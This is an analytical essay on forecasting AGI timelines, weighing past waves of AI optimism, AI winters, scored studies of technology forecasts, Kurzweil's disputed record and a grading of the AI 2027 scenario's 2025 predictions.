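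Some sceptics based their doubts on how earlier technologies had spread. One said that people often predict the death of an old technology and underestimate how attached its users are to it. Another, under the alias Kim, responded to the idea that AI could speed up its own development. Kim argued that earlier technologies had also fed back into their own production without causing an explosion in growth. Books had spread the knowledge needed to print more books, trucks had carried parts for more trucks, and computer chips had helped engineers design better chips.

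A concerned participant, Xander, replied that AI would be different because the supply of people to invent things had limited growth in the past. A data centre could add digital researchers much faster than humans can raise and educate children. Kim had already argued that AI companies could hire far more researchers if they were willing to pay for them, so AI that cost as much as a human researcher might not speed anything up. Kim accepted that cheaper AI would be "a different story". The comparison with books and trucks therefore depends on what AI research will cost, which we can't learn from the history of those technologies.

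Another sceptic, Blake, compared warnings about AI with earlier alarms about overpopulation, Halley's Comet, and computers failing on 1 January 2000 (Y2K). Blake also included nuclear war, but conceded that "the jury's still out" on it. This is a weak reference class for two reasons. Some alarms come to nothing because people act on them, as programmers did before 2000. And because nobody would have survived a correct prediction of human extinction, every past prediction that people can look back on must have been wrong.

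These sceptics may not represent superforecasters in general. The organisers chose them partly because their estimates were low, and their initial median of 0.10% for existential catastrophe was below the 0.38% that the median XPT superforecaster gave for extinction alone.

### Credit cards and electricity

LEAP's researchers also analysed 1.7 million words of written rationales from its first three surveys. Superforecasters wrote more than 100 words in 47% of their rationales, compared with 25% for experts. But forecasters who write freely can each choose a different kind of comparison, which makes their answers hard to combine. The panel's question about Nate Silver's technology scale avoids this problem because everyone has to divide 100% among the same levels of impact that AI might reach by 2040.

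In mid-2025, superforecasters most often ranked "technology of the decade", the level of credit cards, as most likely, with 38% putting it first. By spring 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, their most common first choice was "technology of the century", the level of electricity, at 43%. The share of experts who ranked the century level first also rose, from 38% to 53%.

Comparing only first choices can exaggerate a change in opinion. A forecaster who goes from 36% on credit cards and 34% on electricity to the reverse has a new first choice but has hardly changed her mind. Among the experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% moved up by more than one level, and 11% moved down by more than one. The superforecasters' average still rose, so their opinion did shift, but by less than the change in first choice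 suggests.

In 2026, superforecasters on average saw AI as about equally likely to fall short of electricity, match it or exceed it. They gave a 34% chance to the level of electricity, 23% to the level of agriculture and 8.5% to the highest level, that of the rise of humans, which leaves about 34% for credit cards and everything below.

The scale measures how large an impact forecasters expect AI to have by 2040. Choosing electricity doesn't imply that AI will spread at the speed electricity did, and a forecaster who chooses it may well expect AI to spread much faster. The choice also doesn't imply that AGI will exist by 2040, since narrower systems could have a large effect too.

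Each comparison helps with a different question and needs its own data.

| Comparison | Question it helps to answer | Data it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Failed predictions about AI | How far should a forecaster discount claims that AGI is near? | A representative set of dated AI predictions, including cautious and correct ones |
| Experts' optimism about their own field | How should a forecaster adjust specialists' dates? | Specialists' and outsiders' forecasts of the same events, with the outcomes |
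| AI methods that stalled | Could progress stop before AGI, and for how long? | When each method slowed down, and how long researchers took to find the next |
| Milestones that came early | Do current forecasts put AI progress too late? | Forecasts of milestones chosen in advance, including those that came late or not at all |
| The spread of earlier technologies | How long after AGI exists will most people and firms use it? | Yearly adoption figures from the first working version, including for technologies that failed |
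| The Industrial Revolution and other periods of growth | How much could AGI speed up the economy? | Long-run estimates of output, with their margins of error |
| Past alarms such as Y2K | How often do warnings of disaster prove right? | A full list of warnings, including those that came true and those that people acted on |
| Extinctions after humans arrived | What happens to a species when a more intelligent one appears? | Counts of the species that survived as well as those that died out |
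| Credit cards, electricity and agriculture | How large will AI's effect be by a given year? | A common measure of each technology's impact at the same age |

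## Do past waves of AI optimism show that AGI is far off?

Past waves of optimism are a good reason to distrust confident dates for AGI, but a much weaker reason to think it is far off, because predictions that it would arrive by 1980 or 2000 would have failed whether it is now ten years away or a hundred. The XPT teams that Hadshar quotes mentioned about 75 years of over-optimism but said little about the predictions, and some of the most famous ones are poor evidence.

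### What early researchers predicted

For Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) traced many AI predictions to their original sources and found that optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973. The table lists some of the boldest predictions from those years.

| Year | Who made it | Prediction | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Herbert Simon and Allen Newell | A computer will be world chess champion within ten years | 1967 |
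| 1959 | I. J. Good | A "really useful artificial brain" in 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5 | 1972–1989 |
| 1960 | Simon | Machines will be able to do any human work within 20 years | 1980 |
| 1962 | Good | Machines will take on the hardest problems in science | 1978 |
| 1967 | Marvin Minsky | The problem of creating AI will be "substantially solved" within a generation | 1990s |
| 1970 | Minsky, as quoted in *Life* magazine | A machine will have average human intelligence in three to eight years | 1973–1978 |
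| 1970 | Good | A machine will far surpass any person intellectually | 1984–2004 |

Simon and Newell, two of the founders of AI research, made four predictions in a 1957 talk published the next year. They expected that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. As Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) points out, the chess prediction came true only in 1997, 40 years after the talk, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov.

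In an email exchange with Rapaport, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again.

Simon's claim that machines would soon be capable of "any work that a man can do" is often dated to 1965, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with customers face to face. It is therefore unclear whether he meant anything as general as AGI, though the prediction was wrong on any reading.

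The Minsky quotation is worse evidence. It comes from *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach added that many of Minsky's colleagues thought his timetable a little wishful and asked for 15 years. Minsky denied making the statement and wrote a long rebuttal. One of the robot's builders said that Darrach had described demonstrations that never took place. The article also misspells the robot's name, which was Shakey, and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". A careful forecaster would leave the quotation out, but this changes the record very little because Minsky's own 1967 prediction failed too.

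Computer scientists were divided on how soon machines would match human intelligence, and the famous quotations come from the more optimistic ones. In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would reach adult human intelligence. According to Muehlhauser, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said longer. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, said in 1977 that it might take anywhere from five to 500 years.

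### Two AI winters

The first AI winter followed a series of official reviews. In 1966, a US committee found that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text, and the government cancelled its funding for such projects. Britain's Science Research Council then asked the mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's opinion of AI. He spent two months on a survey that became the main part of the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

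Lighthill found that most AI researchers were themselves disappointed with the previous 25 years. He blamed the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must search as a problem gets larger. A program that plans ten steps ahead faces ten billion sequences if it has ten options at each step, and about ten trillion if it has 20. Programs succeeded only when their designers built in a lot of human knowledge about one narrow subject, so success in one field did not carry over to the next.

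Lighthill also made an early version of the XPT teams' argument. Respected scientists had written to him that an all-purpose machine intelligence was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He replied that it was wise to compare past predictions with performance before believing new ones, and his doubts about those dates proved correct.

His report damaged confidence in AI among British academics and funders for almost a decade. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA also cut its AI funding in the early 1970s. But historians disagree about how severe this winter was. Muehlhauser cites the AI researcher and historian Nils Nilsson, who thought the promise of useful applications had kept total funding up and called the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes".

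The boom of the 1980s centred on expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to a narrow task. One, R1, configured customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. In 1981, Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The United States and Britain responded with programmes of their own, including a US military one that spent $1 billion between 1983 and 1993.

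At a 1984 panel, near the height of the boom, AI researchers coined the term "AI winter" for the collapse they feared exaggerated expectations would cause. That collapse began around 1987, when the market for specialised AI computers failed and Lisp Machines, one of the companies that made them, went bankrupt. The Fifth Generation project ended in the early 1990s without producing the intelligent computers it had promised.

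The second wave, however, is a poor example of failed AGI predictions. A search of the literature found only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, all based on extrapolating computer power. Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement of the 1980s was mostly about useful narrow programs. If he is right, only the first wave is an example of failed optimism about AGI, and the second was a commercial boom that went bust.

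### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a more recent promise that companies kept late and only in part. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, said he wanted the cars ready before his 11-year-old son was old enough to drive, in four and a half years. In April 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, which did not happen.

Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020, about a year after Urmson's deadline. Self-driving cars were far from general use then. At the end of 2024, they still provided only 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips, the figure Dan Mayland started from in his forecast.

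Scoring each prediction only as met or missed would treat these promises much like predictions of something that never came. For AGI, how late a prediction is matters more than whether it missed its date. Simon and Newell's chess prediction took four times as long to come true as they expected. If the same were true of Simon's 1960 prediction about human work, machines would be able to do all of it by 2040. A single ratio from a board game is not enough to base a forecast on, but it shows that a record of premature predictions is compatible with AGI arriving fairly soon.

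### Counting the predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known attempt to go beyond anecdotes. It uses 257 predictions about AI that two researchers at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) had gathered by searching the literature back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. If a predictor gave a range, he took the midpoint, and if the prediction summarised a group's opinions, he took the median. Some people had predicted a system slightly below human level or far above it, and he used their dates unchanged.

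Armstrong and Sotala tested the old joke that AI is always 20 years away. Of the predictions labelled "expert", 21 of 62 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 labelled "non-expert". This is a noticeable cluster, but nearly two-thirds of the predictions fell outside it. The researchers also tested a rumour that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. The data did not support the rumour, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

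Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding was that experts and non-experts gave almost identical predictions. Grace (2016) reported in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that this finding rested on a spreadsheet error, and both authors agreed. They had used a column that recorded how each prediction was justified, with "expert authority" as one possible answer. An AI researcher who gave an argument could therefore count as a non-expert, while a journalist who relied on experts could count as an expert. Some people, including Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good, appeared in both groups.

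Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

He warned that the data were very sparse. Still, the differences are large and suggest that a predictor's choice of career matters more than expertise in general. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it, so AGI researchers' optimism may have led them to the field as well as resulting from what they know.

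AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the collection. The group removed duplicates, survey results and entries that were not about general AI, and added some missing predictions, which left 65. All six predictions from before 1980 put AI less than 30 years away, and 30 years was the median for the whole set. If early predictors had been no more optimistic than later ones, the chance of all six falling below the median would be one half to the sixth power, or 1.6%. The founders of the field do seem to have been more optimistic than later predictors.

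AI Impacts also found that people who make public statements give dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people do in surveys. Someone who expects AGI in a hundred years has little reason to announce it. Public predictions therefore make the field look more optimistic than it was, and forecasters who discount AGI predictions because past public ones failed should discount survey answers less.

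The collection can't provide a success rate either. Fifteen of the 95 predictions had failed by 2012, and none had succeeded, because AGI did not exist. Armstrong and Sotala were troubled that the failed predictions placed AI about as far ahead as the others did. But a prediction made in 1990 could have failed by 2012 only if it placed AI less than 22 years ahead, so failed predictions are bound to be short-range ones. Armstrong and Sotala finally advised being much more uncertain about any date for AI, but they did not argue for a later one.

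### What a failed prediction is evidence of

Suppose a forecaster knows that AGI will arrive in either 2035 or 2135, and considers the two dates equally likely. She then learns that every prediction of AGI for a year before 2026 has failed. The chance of this was 100% whichever date is correct. Under Bayes' rule, she multiplies her odds by the ratio of the chances under the two dates, which is 1, so she should still think the dates equally likely, however many predictions failed.

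Real forecasters don't know that AGI was impossible before 2026, so they can learn something from its absence. Suppose a forecaster starts out considering two views equally likely. On the first, AGI takes decades to develop and had a 30% chance of arriving by now. On the second, it takes centuries and had a 2% chance. The chance of seeing no AGI by now was then 70% on the "decades" view and 98% on the "centuries" view, so her probability for "centuries" rises from 50% to 58% (98 / (98 + 70)). If the chance of arrival by now had been 90% on the "decades" view, her probability for "centuries" would have risen to 91%.

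The failures of the 1960s are therefore strong evidence only if success was likely then, and it probably wasn't. Even in Darrach's flattering account, the computer that controlled Shakey held a little over seven million bits, which is less than one megabyte. If AGI needs anything like the computing power of today's leading AI systems, nobody could have built it in 1970, and the failure to do so is little evidence about whether anyone could build it in 2040.

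Failed predictions of AGI are better evidence about the reliability of the people who made them than about when AGI will arrive. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI is near, and then AI researchers announce that it is. If they would do so 90% of the time when AGI is near and 30% of the time when it is not, she should raise her probability to 75%. If their record suggests that they would do so 80% of the time even when AGI is not near, she should raise it only to 53%. A poor record makes the announcement weaker evidence that AGI is near, but the announcement would be evidence against this only if researchers made such announcements more often when AGI was far off than when it was near.

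Forecasters commonly add years to the dates that experts predict for AGI. A forecaster who decides that the experts are biased toward early dates should move her own estimate later only if she based it on theirs.

### The sceptic's reply

A sceptic can accept this arithmetic and still argue that researchers repeatedly mistook success at one task for progress towards general intelligence because they could not see how much remained to be done. Many of AI's founders believed that a machine able to play great chess would have captured the core of human thought, but Deep Blue played great chess and could do nothing else.

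The computer designer Danny Hillis visited MIT's AI laboratory in 1974 and found it growing very fast. When he joined it a few years later, the methods behind its simple demonstrations were failing on larger problems. A 1982 article in *Fortune* used the term "first-step fallacy" for the assumption that a simple working system is the first step to an intelligent machine.

Optimists in each wave also had a good reason to think theirs was different. In 1957 Simon and Newell could point to a program that proved mathematical theorems, and in the 1980s companies could point to the money they had saved. People who find today's systems impressive may be making the same mistake, and they would not be able to tell from their own impressions.

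This argument is stronger than the count of failures because it concerns the evidence that forecasters rely on now. If impressive demonstrations have misled people before, new ones are weaker evidence for AGI than they seem. But the argument rests on a very small sample, since only one of the earlier waves was mainly about general intelligence. It also can't be used to estimate how long the hidden difficulties will take to overcome, which could be five years or a hundred. It justifies a wider range of dates, with more probability on late ones, but not any particular delay.

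Some of the difficulties facing AI were visible in the 1960s. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a critique of the AI methods of the day. Muehlhauser judges it largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons, though he admits that this is easier to see in hindsight. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in 1961 that tasks such as recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different kind of computer, in which no single component had an easily described function. Neural networks, the basis of today's leading systems, fit that description well, although they run on conventional chips.

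Dreyfus and Shannon did better than the optimists by explaining what the existing methods lacked. A sceptic today can do the same, but would have to name different obstacles. In 1973 Lighthill wrote that recognising handwriting seemed completely out of reach. He considered the money spent on recognising ordinary speech wasted, and he saw little future for machine translation. Computers now do all three routinely. A sceptic could say that these tasks, like chess, turned out not to require general intelligence. That may be true, but each such case leaves fewer tasks that might require it.

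### How the present boom compares

The present boom is far larger than the one in the 1980s. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, according to a standard textbook that Muehlhauser quotes. Today the leading AI companies have sales of tens of billions of dollars a year, and a handful of technology companies together invest hundreds of billions a year, much of it in data centres for AI. These companies invest as much in a few days as the US military's programme of the 1980s spent in ten years. Prices have roughly tripled since then, which explains only a small part of the difference.

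Growth is a less convincing difference between the current wave and earlier ones. If the AI industry of the 1980s grew about a thousandfold in eight years, it doubled roughly every ten months, and an AI winter still followed. Revenue can grow quickly because customers want what a technology does now, whether or not the technology will keep improving.

The current AI boom differs from the expert systems boom of the 1980s more clearly in individual use than in business adoption. By the late 1980s, nearly every major US corporation had its own AI group and was using expert systems or looking into them. DuPont had 100 in use and 500 in development, which together with R1 might have looked like proof that AI had arrived. But expert systems were mostly tools for specialists inside companies, whereas hundreds of millions of people now use AI chatbots directly.

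The most relevant difference for AGI is that current systems are more general. Specialists had to write new rules for every expert system, a limitation Lighthill identified in 1973. R1 could configure computers but could not have advised a chemist at DuPont. A single language model can translate, write programs and answer questions about chemistry without separate rules for each. This removes one well-documented reason the earlier waves stalled, though there may be others.

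The boom could still end in a third winter. Investors have spent hundreds of billions and may withdraw if they don't earn large profits soon enough, even if the technology keeps improving. But by the usual dates, the earlier winters lasted around a decade at most, and research continued through both. If a third one stopped all progress for ten years, a forecaster who expected AGI in 2045 would have to move her date to 2055, but the delay alone wouldn't justify a date of 2100 or later.

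## How accurate are technologists about breakthroughs in their own field?

Specialists have been badly wrong about breakthroughs in their own fields, sometimes too optimistic and sometimes too pessimistic. When researchers score large sets of old technology forecasts by a strict rule, roughly a third come true close to the predicted date. Many predicted events never happen, and of those that do, about as many come early as late. AI insiders' recent forecasts have mostly been too early, though nobody yet knows how late the events will be.

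### Famous mistakes

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting of British scientists that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* and soon afterwards thought of the chain reaction, in which a neutron that hits one nucleus releases more neutrons, which then hit others. Physicists had a reactor running nine years later. In Rutherford's defence, he was judging the methods of his day, which used far more energy than they released. Szilard had no suitable material for a chain reaction until chemists split uranium in 1938.

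In 1908, Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for 50 years. The brothers themselves flew in 1903. Wilbur had made the prediction after a disappointing season of glider trials, so it may have reflected his mood more than a considered forecast.

Fusion researchers, by contrast, have been too optimistic. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that someone would find a way to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. In December 2022 a US laboratory first got more energy from a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel, but powering the lasers took about a hundred times as much energy as the reaction released. There is still no fusion power station. Some of the missed dates depended on funding. A 1976 US government plan gave several dates for a demonstration reactor, each based on a different budget, and actual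 spending soon fell below the lowest budget under which the plan expected a reactor.

We can't estimate how often specialists are wrong from these cases, which people remember because the specialists were wrong. Muehlhauser (2019) complains in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that most arguments for or against the possibility of long-range forecasting just list a few forecasts that look prescient or a few that failed badly. To get an error rate, someone has to collect forecasts, including dull ones, without regard to how they turned out, and score them all by the same rule.

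### What the scored studies found

Four studies come close to answering this question. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) scored a famous list of 100 innovations from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) checked forecasts that the team had gathered for the US Department of Defense. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a follow-up for Open Philanthropy by a member of that team, covered only forecasts for ten or more years ahead. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) examined what writers in the 1990s had expected of warfare in 2020.

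| Study | Forecasts scored | What counted as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations "very likely" by 2000 | Eight judges, on average, rated it a good prediction that had materialised | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 technology forecasts | The event happened within 30% of the forecast's time span, either side of the predicted year | 38–39% up to 10 years ahead, 14% beyond |
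| Mullins | 435 forecasts, 128 of them about technology | The same 30% rule, or the forecast's own range of dates | 35% overall, 37% for technology |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies | A tested, marketed or fielded system existed anywhere in the world by 2020, with partial credit | 76% on average |

Much of the gap between 14% and 76% comes from differences in scoring. Suppose someone predicted in 1995 that a weapon would exist in 2020, and it appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count this as a success, because the weapon existed by 2020. Under the 30% rule, a 25-year forecast can be off by at most seven and a half years, so the same forecast would fail for being too pessimistic.

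Kott and Perconti were lenient in other ways too. They removed forecasts that were too vague to judge, and a technology could count as achieved without being in wide use. Their ten assessors were senior scientists employed by the US Army, which funds such research, and they didn't count the technologies that the forecasters had failed to foresee. But they also made the forecasts harder to fulfil by deleting caveats such as "if research makes sufficient progress" and by finishing the assessment two years before the target date.

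A success rate also means little unless we know how confident the forecasters were and how hard the questions were. Most forecasters in these sets gave no probabilities, but Kahn and Wiener came close. They wrote that a responsible person could argue that each of their 100 innovations was very likely by 2000, and that they would probably agree in 90 to 95% of cases. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, considers a milder reading but thinks Kahn and Wiener did expect 90 to 95% of the list to come true. They also gave odds of up to five to one in favour, or 83%, to a second list of "less likely" innovations, so they must have thought the items on the main list were likelier than that. About 45% of the innovations on the main list came true.

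The judges could rate an innovation "not yet" instead of wrong, so some of the other 55% on that list may only have been premature.

#### Which fields people predicted well

The studies agree most clearly that forecasts about computing and information technology are more accurate than forecasts about other subjects. Albright found that about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on computers and communication were right, against less than half in other fields. The pervasive use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts direct to people's homes were among the best-rated forecasts, while human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were among the worst. In Kott and Perconti's set, forecasts about technologies for gathering and processing information scored 0.87, and those about technologies with physical effects, such as guns and vehicles, scored 0.65. Fye and colleagues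 found forecasts about computers and robots more accurate than the rest, though they could not explain why.

Albright's explanation is that by 1967 computers had been getting steadily cheaper and more capable, and forecasters could assume this would continue. The same assumption failed in other fields. The economist John Kay points out that anyone who projected the past pace of progress forward from 1966 would have expected far too much in materials, transport and medicines, and too little only in electronics.

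AI is an information technology, which is a reason to trust forecasts about it more than forecasts about fusion. But most of the successful forecasts were about extensions of existing technology, such as business computers and communication satellites, which were already in use in 1967. AGI would be a new kind of system, and its arrival depends on more than the price of computing.

#### Do experts do better?

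*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) is the most direct test of whether knowing a field helps people predict its future. It compared Americans' predictions from those decades with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the particular subject was unrelated to it. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

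Mullins found that forecasts succeeded 48% of the time when they extrapolated a quantity, 38% when they used a model, and 16% when they came from asking experts. But 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single 1964 study by the RAND Corporation, so the 16% reflects that panel more than experts in general. A 1976 report on space technology by NASA engineers is a better example of specialists writing about their own field. Of its 37 forecasts, 15 (41%) succeeded. The errors were either under a year or very large.

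Mullins concludes that every method did better than an uninformed guess, which she puts at 21%, but her test does not support this for expert opinion. The test could only show that a method was worse than guessing, and the RAND panel's lower score was not low enough to show that. Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, is also not convinced by its model of a guess.

Fye and colleagues had found that a larger number of the events experts predicted had happened, and concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, while quantitative methods are best at predicting when. But in Mullins's data, after she removed outliers, only 19 of the 58 events predicted by experts had happened, a smaller share than for extrapolation, models or scenarios. Most of the expert forecasts came from one panel, so neither result should carry much weight.

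#### How far ahead, and in which direction

Fye and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply beyond ten years. Mullins found no such fall, with success rates of 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 36% for longer ones. But the 30% rule allows a margin of three years on a ten-year forecast and nine years on a 30-year one, so the similar rates don't mean that people can date an event 30 years away as precisely as one ten years away.

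Both studies found that forecasts erred early about as often as late. This does not rule out optimism among technologists, because researchers can measure an event's delay only once it has happened. Mullins's comparison uses only the 236 forecasts, out of 423, for which she knew when the event occurred. It would exclude the forecast of human hibernation, which was far too optimistic.

The clearest example is the RAND panel, where the 19 predicted events that did happen came six years earlier than the experts had expected, on average. Most of the others had not happened decades later. Some of the 19 may be misreadings, because the panel also predicted things that seem to have existed already, such as a light rocket weapon for infantry. Still, the pattern suggests that specialists can be too cautious about technology that proves feasible and too hopeful about the rest. If so, adding a fixed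 number of years to every expert's date is the wrong correction.

### Kurzweil's disputed record

Two XPT teams cited Ray Kurzweil as a warning and one cited him as an authority. His accuracy depends on who grades it. Kurzweil has claimed 86%, usually broken down as 115 of 147 predictions correct and another 12 "essentially correct", meaning a year or two off. One widely read article supported this claim by linking to a list of his predictions. The programmer Dan Luu checked that list and found that 7% were accurate.

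The 30% rule also counts near misses in time as correct for forecasts of seven years or more, so doing so is not especially lenient. The 12 near misses account for only eight points of the 86%, so the larger dispute must be over which predictions to count and whether what exists today is what he described. A grader can call a prediction fulfilled if a product somewhere roughly fits the wording, or require the product to be as common and capable as the wording suggests. Because the score depends on such choices, a single percentage for a futurist is nearly meaningless unless the grader publishes the reasoning for each item, as Luu did.

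Kurzweil's forecast about lifespans is easier to judge. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year, so that a living person's remaining lifespan would never run out. According to Luu, the actual gain at the time was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up. By 2016 Kurzweil expected the change by 2029, 18 years later than he had first forecast.

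Luu also scored people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and none did well. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%. People with deep knowledge of one industry did better. Steve Yegge, a software engineer who had worked at Amazon and Google, was right half the time, and Microsoft's early leaders had a very accurate picture of where computing was going, though their dates were too vague to score. Luu warns that he picked these better forecasters from memory, and people tend to remember those who were right, so the comparison is only a weak reason to listen to engineers rather than professional futurists.

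### AI forecasts that have come due

In March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. The first part failed as a forecast about programmers everywhere. That October Amodei said the 90% prediction had come true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it works with. Outsiders can't easily check this, and it is unclear who "wrote" code that a machine drafted and a person corrected. But the forecast was much closer to the truth at the company that makes the tool than in the rest of the economy. Insiders may misjudge how soon other people will use a system even when they know what it can do.

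*2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of dated forecasts, includes several clearer misses. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, which the collection grades as mostly false. Victor Taelin, who runs a small AI company, offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as a program that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could, and the company did not have one by then. The AI developer Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and none did. McLau's miss is the least serious of the three because he left a 40% chance of being wrong.

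#### Grading AI 2027

The most thorough test so far is of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others. Kokotajlo had reviewed the Good Judgment Project's data in 2019, then worked at OpenAI and left before the scenario was published. It describes AI progress month by month, with AI advancing during 2027 from automating all coding to superintelligence, far beyond human ability.

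AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the group's own numerical predictions with what happened. It gives each prediction an estimated pace, where 1 means reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means it moved half as fast. The overall estimate was about 0.65. At that pace, something the scenario put two years ahead would take 37 months, which would fail the 30% rule.

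The individual results vary widely. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best system scored 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. AI's time horizon for coding (the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate) rose 1.04 times as fast as in a trajectory from the authors' own model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in their published graph, which contained an error.

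The overall figure also depends on how the predictions are averaged. It gives each category equal weight so that computing power, the subject of seven of the 15 predictions, does not dominate. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 0.75, and their median is 0.84. The lowest grade was for how much AI speeds up AI research. One of the team explained in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that this grade was low mostly because they had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start. They had been wrong more about where AI stood in early 2025 than about how fast it would improve.

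Later in 2026 the authors raised their estimate to between 0.7 and 0.9, and Kokotajlo used 0.75. They had dropped the predictions about mid-2025 test scores and late-2025 computing power, which may explain part of the rise.

The authors graded their own work, but they published every prediction and its outcome, and a verdict of "too fast" does not flatter them. That verdict may also overstate how wrong they were. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's own median for AI that codes better than the best human programmers was 2030, three years later than in the scenario, so he had expected part of the gap between the scenario and reality.

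#### Forecasts that ran late

Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario in 2021, covering the years to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls it almost entirely right, though the post's writer worked on *AI 2027* and is not neutral. Two of the errors the post lists are events that happened sooner than Kokotajlo predicted. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in late 2022 instead of 2025, and the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022 instead of mid-2024. The flood of AI propaganda he expected did not come.

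Ajeya Cotra's estimate of when computing power for transformative AI would be affordable also erred on the late side in one respect. According to a retrospective quoted by a reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she was close on spending and the price of computing but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the real figure was about 200%.

Some people without a stake in AI companies also made forecasts for 2025 that were too high. Respondents to a public forecasting survey expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two.

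### Why insiders expect more, and how much to discount

Commercial interest is the simplest explanation for insiders' early dates, but it seems a better reason to discount a chief executive's public statements than the views of everyone in the field. Amodei and Musk run companies whose investors have to believe that powerful AI is coming, and a bold date attracts capital and staff. But *AI 2027* was written by people who sell no AI, and it also overshot, as did the survey's respondents. If commercial interest were the main cause, industry professionals on the LEAP panel should also have stood out from its economists and academics, and they did not.

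Selection has more support. In Armstrong's sparse data, AGI researchers gave earlier dates than other AI researchers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* also found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher test scores for 2025 than people who expected it later. Epoch AI notes that this link was not guaranteed, since a person could expect rapid gains on tests and still think the tests are weak evidence about human-level AI. Forecasters on the whole overshot the 2025 scores, so those with early AGI dates probably overshot by more.

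Insiders might also expect more progress because they know about unreleased systems and failed experiments. Inside knowledge may also be why the nuclear specialists did well in the study by Tetlock and colleagues. It should help AI researchers most in forecasting the next year or two, because the relevant systems already exist in some form. Whether it helps in forecasting AGI is much less clear if AGI needs methods nobody has invented, and Wise's results suggest that knowing the field may not help at all.

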